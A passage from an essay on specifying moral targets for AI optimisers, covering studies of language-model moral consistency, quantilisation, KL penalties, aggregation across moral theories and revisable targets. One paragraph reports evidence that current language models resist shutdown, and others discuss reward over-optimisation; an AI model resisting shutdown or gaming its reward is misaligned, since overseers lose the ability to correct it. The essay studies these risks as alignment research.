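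Researchers gave Delphi adapted versions of psychological questionnaires. Its answers agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally and with none of the statements that harming someone can be justified for a greater good. Overall, its answers tended to resemble the views of the kind of people who supplied its training data, who were probably younger and better educated than Americans in general.

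On one questionnaire, Delphi agreed with all the statements and rejected almost every direct negation, so the researchers had to write milder opposing statements to find any differences. A score on such a test depends partly on how the model handles words like "sometimes".

In August 2026, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tested three fairly small language models in *Incoherent by Design?*: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They wrote four scenarios and asked each model about each one in nine ways, three for each of three ethical traditions. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism by their consequences, and virtue ethics by the character they express. With help from another AI system, the researchers translated the 108 answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between answers to the same scenario within the same tradition.

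| Tradition | Contradictory pairs of answers |
|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 |

These counts are sums of the paper's results for each model and scenario. For the last two traditions, they give somewhat lower averages than the paper prints. The paper's headline figure of 78% is the highest for any combination of scenario and tradition, and represents seven of nine pairs. All nine pairs concern whether to tell a dying woman with dementia that her dead husband is at the grocery store.

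In the scenario closest to a trade-off between lives, a hospital director funds pain relief for ten terminally ill children instead of a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year. Six of the 27 pairs were contradictory, and five of those came from Llama.

I doubt all of these were real contradictions. In one example, Llama's first answer was that the morality of the lie depends on motives and consequences, and its second was that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the woman from harm. The researchers recorded this as an inconsistency, but most people would consider them two versions of the same answer.

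The versions of each question also differed in more than their wording. In one version of a scenario about library funding, small rural branches would benefit enormously, while in another, an even split of the money would reduce total use. A consistent utilitarian could reasonably answer the two differently. The study also never repeated a question in the same form, so it can't separate the effect of framing from ordinary randomness in a model's output.

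Inferring exchange rates between lives would be harder still. A researcher could ask a model to choose between ten lives in one country and thirty in another, repeat this thousands of times with different numbers, and fit a value curve for each country. But depending on the curves, the exchange rate could change with the number of lives. If the fitted values were 1.0 × ln N for one country and 1.1 × ln N for another, ten lives in the second would be worth about 13 in the first, while a million would be worth about four million. A forced choice can also make indifference look like a preference, as Bigman and Gray argued about the Moral Machine.

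### Using only judgements that nearly everyone shares

Designers could fit the target only to judgements that almost everyone accepts once they understand the question. They would keep the coastguard's choice and drop questions that split people evenly, as the reminder version of the extinction question did. This would remove many noisy answers, and few people would have to live under a formula built on intuitions they reject.

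However, the filter would discard most of the evidence about extended cases, which is where the target needs evidence. Both A and B would pass. The remaining judgements could also be incompatible despite wide agreement, as Huemer's two steps show.

A cautious designer could keep every target that fits the shared judgements and let the optimiser act only when all those targets agree. The optimiser would save the five sailors, but it would have no instruction about the one-in-100,000 chance of 10^16 lives.

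### Ceilings and milder searches

Another approach is to limit how much value the target can give to extreme outcomes. Target B does this with a ceiling, which decision theorists also use to avoid fanaticism. The ceiling removes most of the reason to sacrifice everything else for an enormous population. But ordinary judgements can't show how high it should be, since a ceiling a thousand times higher would fit them just as well. And although a trillion lives achieve 99% of the possible value on B, an optimiser with no other goal will still pursue the ten trillion that achieve 99.9%.

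*Quantilisation* keeps the target but weakens the search. The designer starts with a collection of plans that ordinary people might propose, ranks them by the target, and has the system pick one at random from, say, the top 1%. Any plan is then at most 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the whole collection. If one plan in a million would be a disaster, the system picks a disaster at most once in 10,000 choices, even if the target wrongly gives disasters the highest scores, whereas a maximiser with that target would pick one every time.

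The guarantee holds only if the starting set of plans is safe, and it weakens as choices are repeated. If each choice has a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent choices is 63%.

Developers of language models use a related method, penalising KL divergence to keep the model close to its original behaviour. But the penalty limits the average change rather than the change in any single answer's probability. Suppose an answer with an original probability of 10^-20 has a mistaken score of a million. Raising its probability to one in 1,000 adds 1,000 to the average score but only about 0.04 to the divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that such a penalty therefore doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors.

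Marklund and colleagues prove that a moderate amount of optimisation can still be useful. Under a mild condition, even a little information about people's values is enough for some target, optimised to some level, to do better than acting with no information. This result, which they call *Goldilocks' law*, shows that a suitable level exists but not how to find it.

Caution also gives up value, as they acknowledge. If the quality of plans follows a bell curve, the top 1% are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical plan, while the best of a million is about 4.9 better. If value has a heavy tail, with each standard deviation of quality multiplying it by ten, a typical plan in the top 1% is worth well under a hundredth as much as the best.

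How serious this loss is depends on which target is right. A civilisation that stops at ten billion lives when it could have had 10^16 gives up 99.9999% of the possible value if A is right, but only half if B is. A designer therefore can't decide how cautious to be without taking some view on which target is right, the question that caution was meant to avoid.

### Giving weight to several moral theories

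A designer who is unsure which theory is right could combine the theories' scores. The obvious method is to multiply each theory's score by a weight and add the results, as one would with uncertainty about facts.

When we add the theories' weighted values, the theory with the largest numbers can determine the result. Suppose we give A a weight of 1% and B a weight of 99%, and choose between ten billion lives for certain and a one-in-1,000 chance of 10^16 lives. The weighted sum is about 20 times larger for the gamble, although we are nearly sure that B is correct and B strongly favours the safe option.

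Another method is to raise each score to the power of its weight and multiply the results, a rule known as the *Nash product*. In this example, the safe option's product is more than 400 times higher. The method also doesn't require comparing units across theories, because multiplying all of A's scores by a thousand doesn't change the ranking.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which rule people find more intuitive. American participants read about three proposals that would affect three groups of equal size and chose the best compromise. In one scenario, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another would cut it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

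When the rules disagreed, 54% of answers followed the product and 17% followed the sum. With charts, between 67% and 76% followed the product. The charts mattered because participants found the numbers alone difficult. Even when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of answers matched it without a chart.

GPT-4, a language model from 2023, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But on simple scenarios where both rules recommended the same proposal, it picked that proposal no more often than chance in three of four conditions. On scenarios with more varied numbers, it did better than chance throughout. Something other than either rule may therefore partly explain its apparent preference for fair compromises.

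These results support using the product to compromise between people, but it may not be the right way to compromise between theories. A low score for a theory is unfair to nobody, unlike a proposal that leaves one group of people with almost nothing. The product also needs a baseline. Moore and colleagues used only scores of at least one, since the rule breaks down for smaller numbers. A future with more suffering than happiness has a negative score on many theories, so a designer would have to choose a new zero point, and that choice could change the ranking.

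### Keeping the target open to revision

All of these methods fix something in advance. A designer could instead let people change the target as they learn more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that such updates can improve outcomes in their model. At each stage, the target tracks the feature for which extra resources do the most good and the one for which they do the least, while everything else stays constant. Each trade then moves resources to where they do more good.

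Neth objects that this requires knowing how much every feature matters, and people use simplified targets because they don't know this. He describes a less demanding version, which is to optimise the best target available, stop if things start getting worse, and then write a better target. Overseers only need to know whether true value is rising or falling.

People can disagree about whether a change is a loss. Forethought gives the example of family size. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian might see the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss of wellbeing, while many others see no loss. Two overseers with these views would stop the same optimiser at different times.

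Revision also has practical limits. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller improvement. Revision also requires that people can stop the system. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. And some choices can't be undone. A society that has settled distant galaxies under target A may be unable to recall the settlers after it decides that B was right.

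Reflecting for longer before making such choices could help. Forethought expects that advanced AI would let each person simulate millions of years of their own moral thinking, from many starting points. But people might rely on AI advisers with different training and end up disagreeing more. Someone would then have to decide whose reflection is allowed to change the target.

### Whether to correct inconsistent answers

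All of this assumes that human judgements are worth preserving, and some clearly aren't. A system whose target copied proportion dominance from the rescue studies would save 225 people when it could have saved 230. It seems better to correct such a judgement than to build it into a machine.

Random mistakes are fairly easy to correct. Aouad and colleagues found that their law also holds when the comparisons are noisy. Their proof scores each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins, so with enough comparisons the errors mostly cancel out. But errors that push everyone in the same direction don't cancel out. If a question describes outcomes by how many people would "die", a million more answers to the same wording will make the target more precise without removing the bias the wording causes.

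To correct a shared bias, designers need a standard that doesn't depend on the biased answers. They can count the deaths to correct for proportion dominance, but they have no comparable standard for the devil's 50,000 trades.

Nokhiz and colleagues argue that an AI system's moral views must be coherent before anyone can align them with human values. But Neth points out that an AI system could obey every axiom of decision theory and still kill everyone, so we should expect little from coherence alone. Targets A and B are both coherent, so a designer who removed every contradiction from people's answers about ordinary rescues would still have to choose between them.
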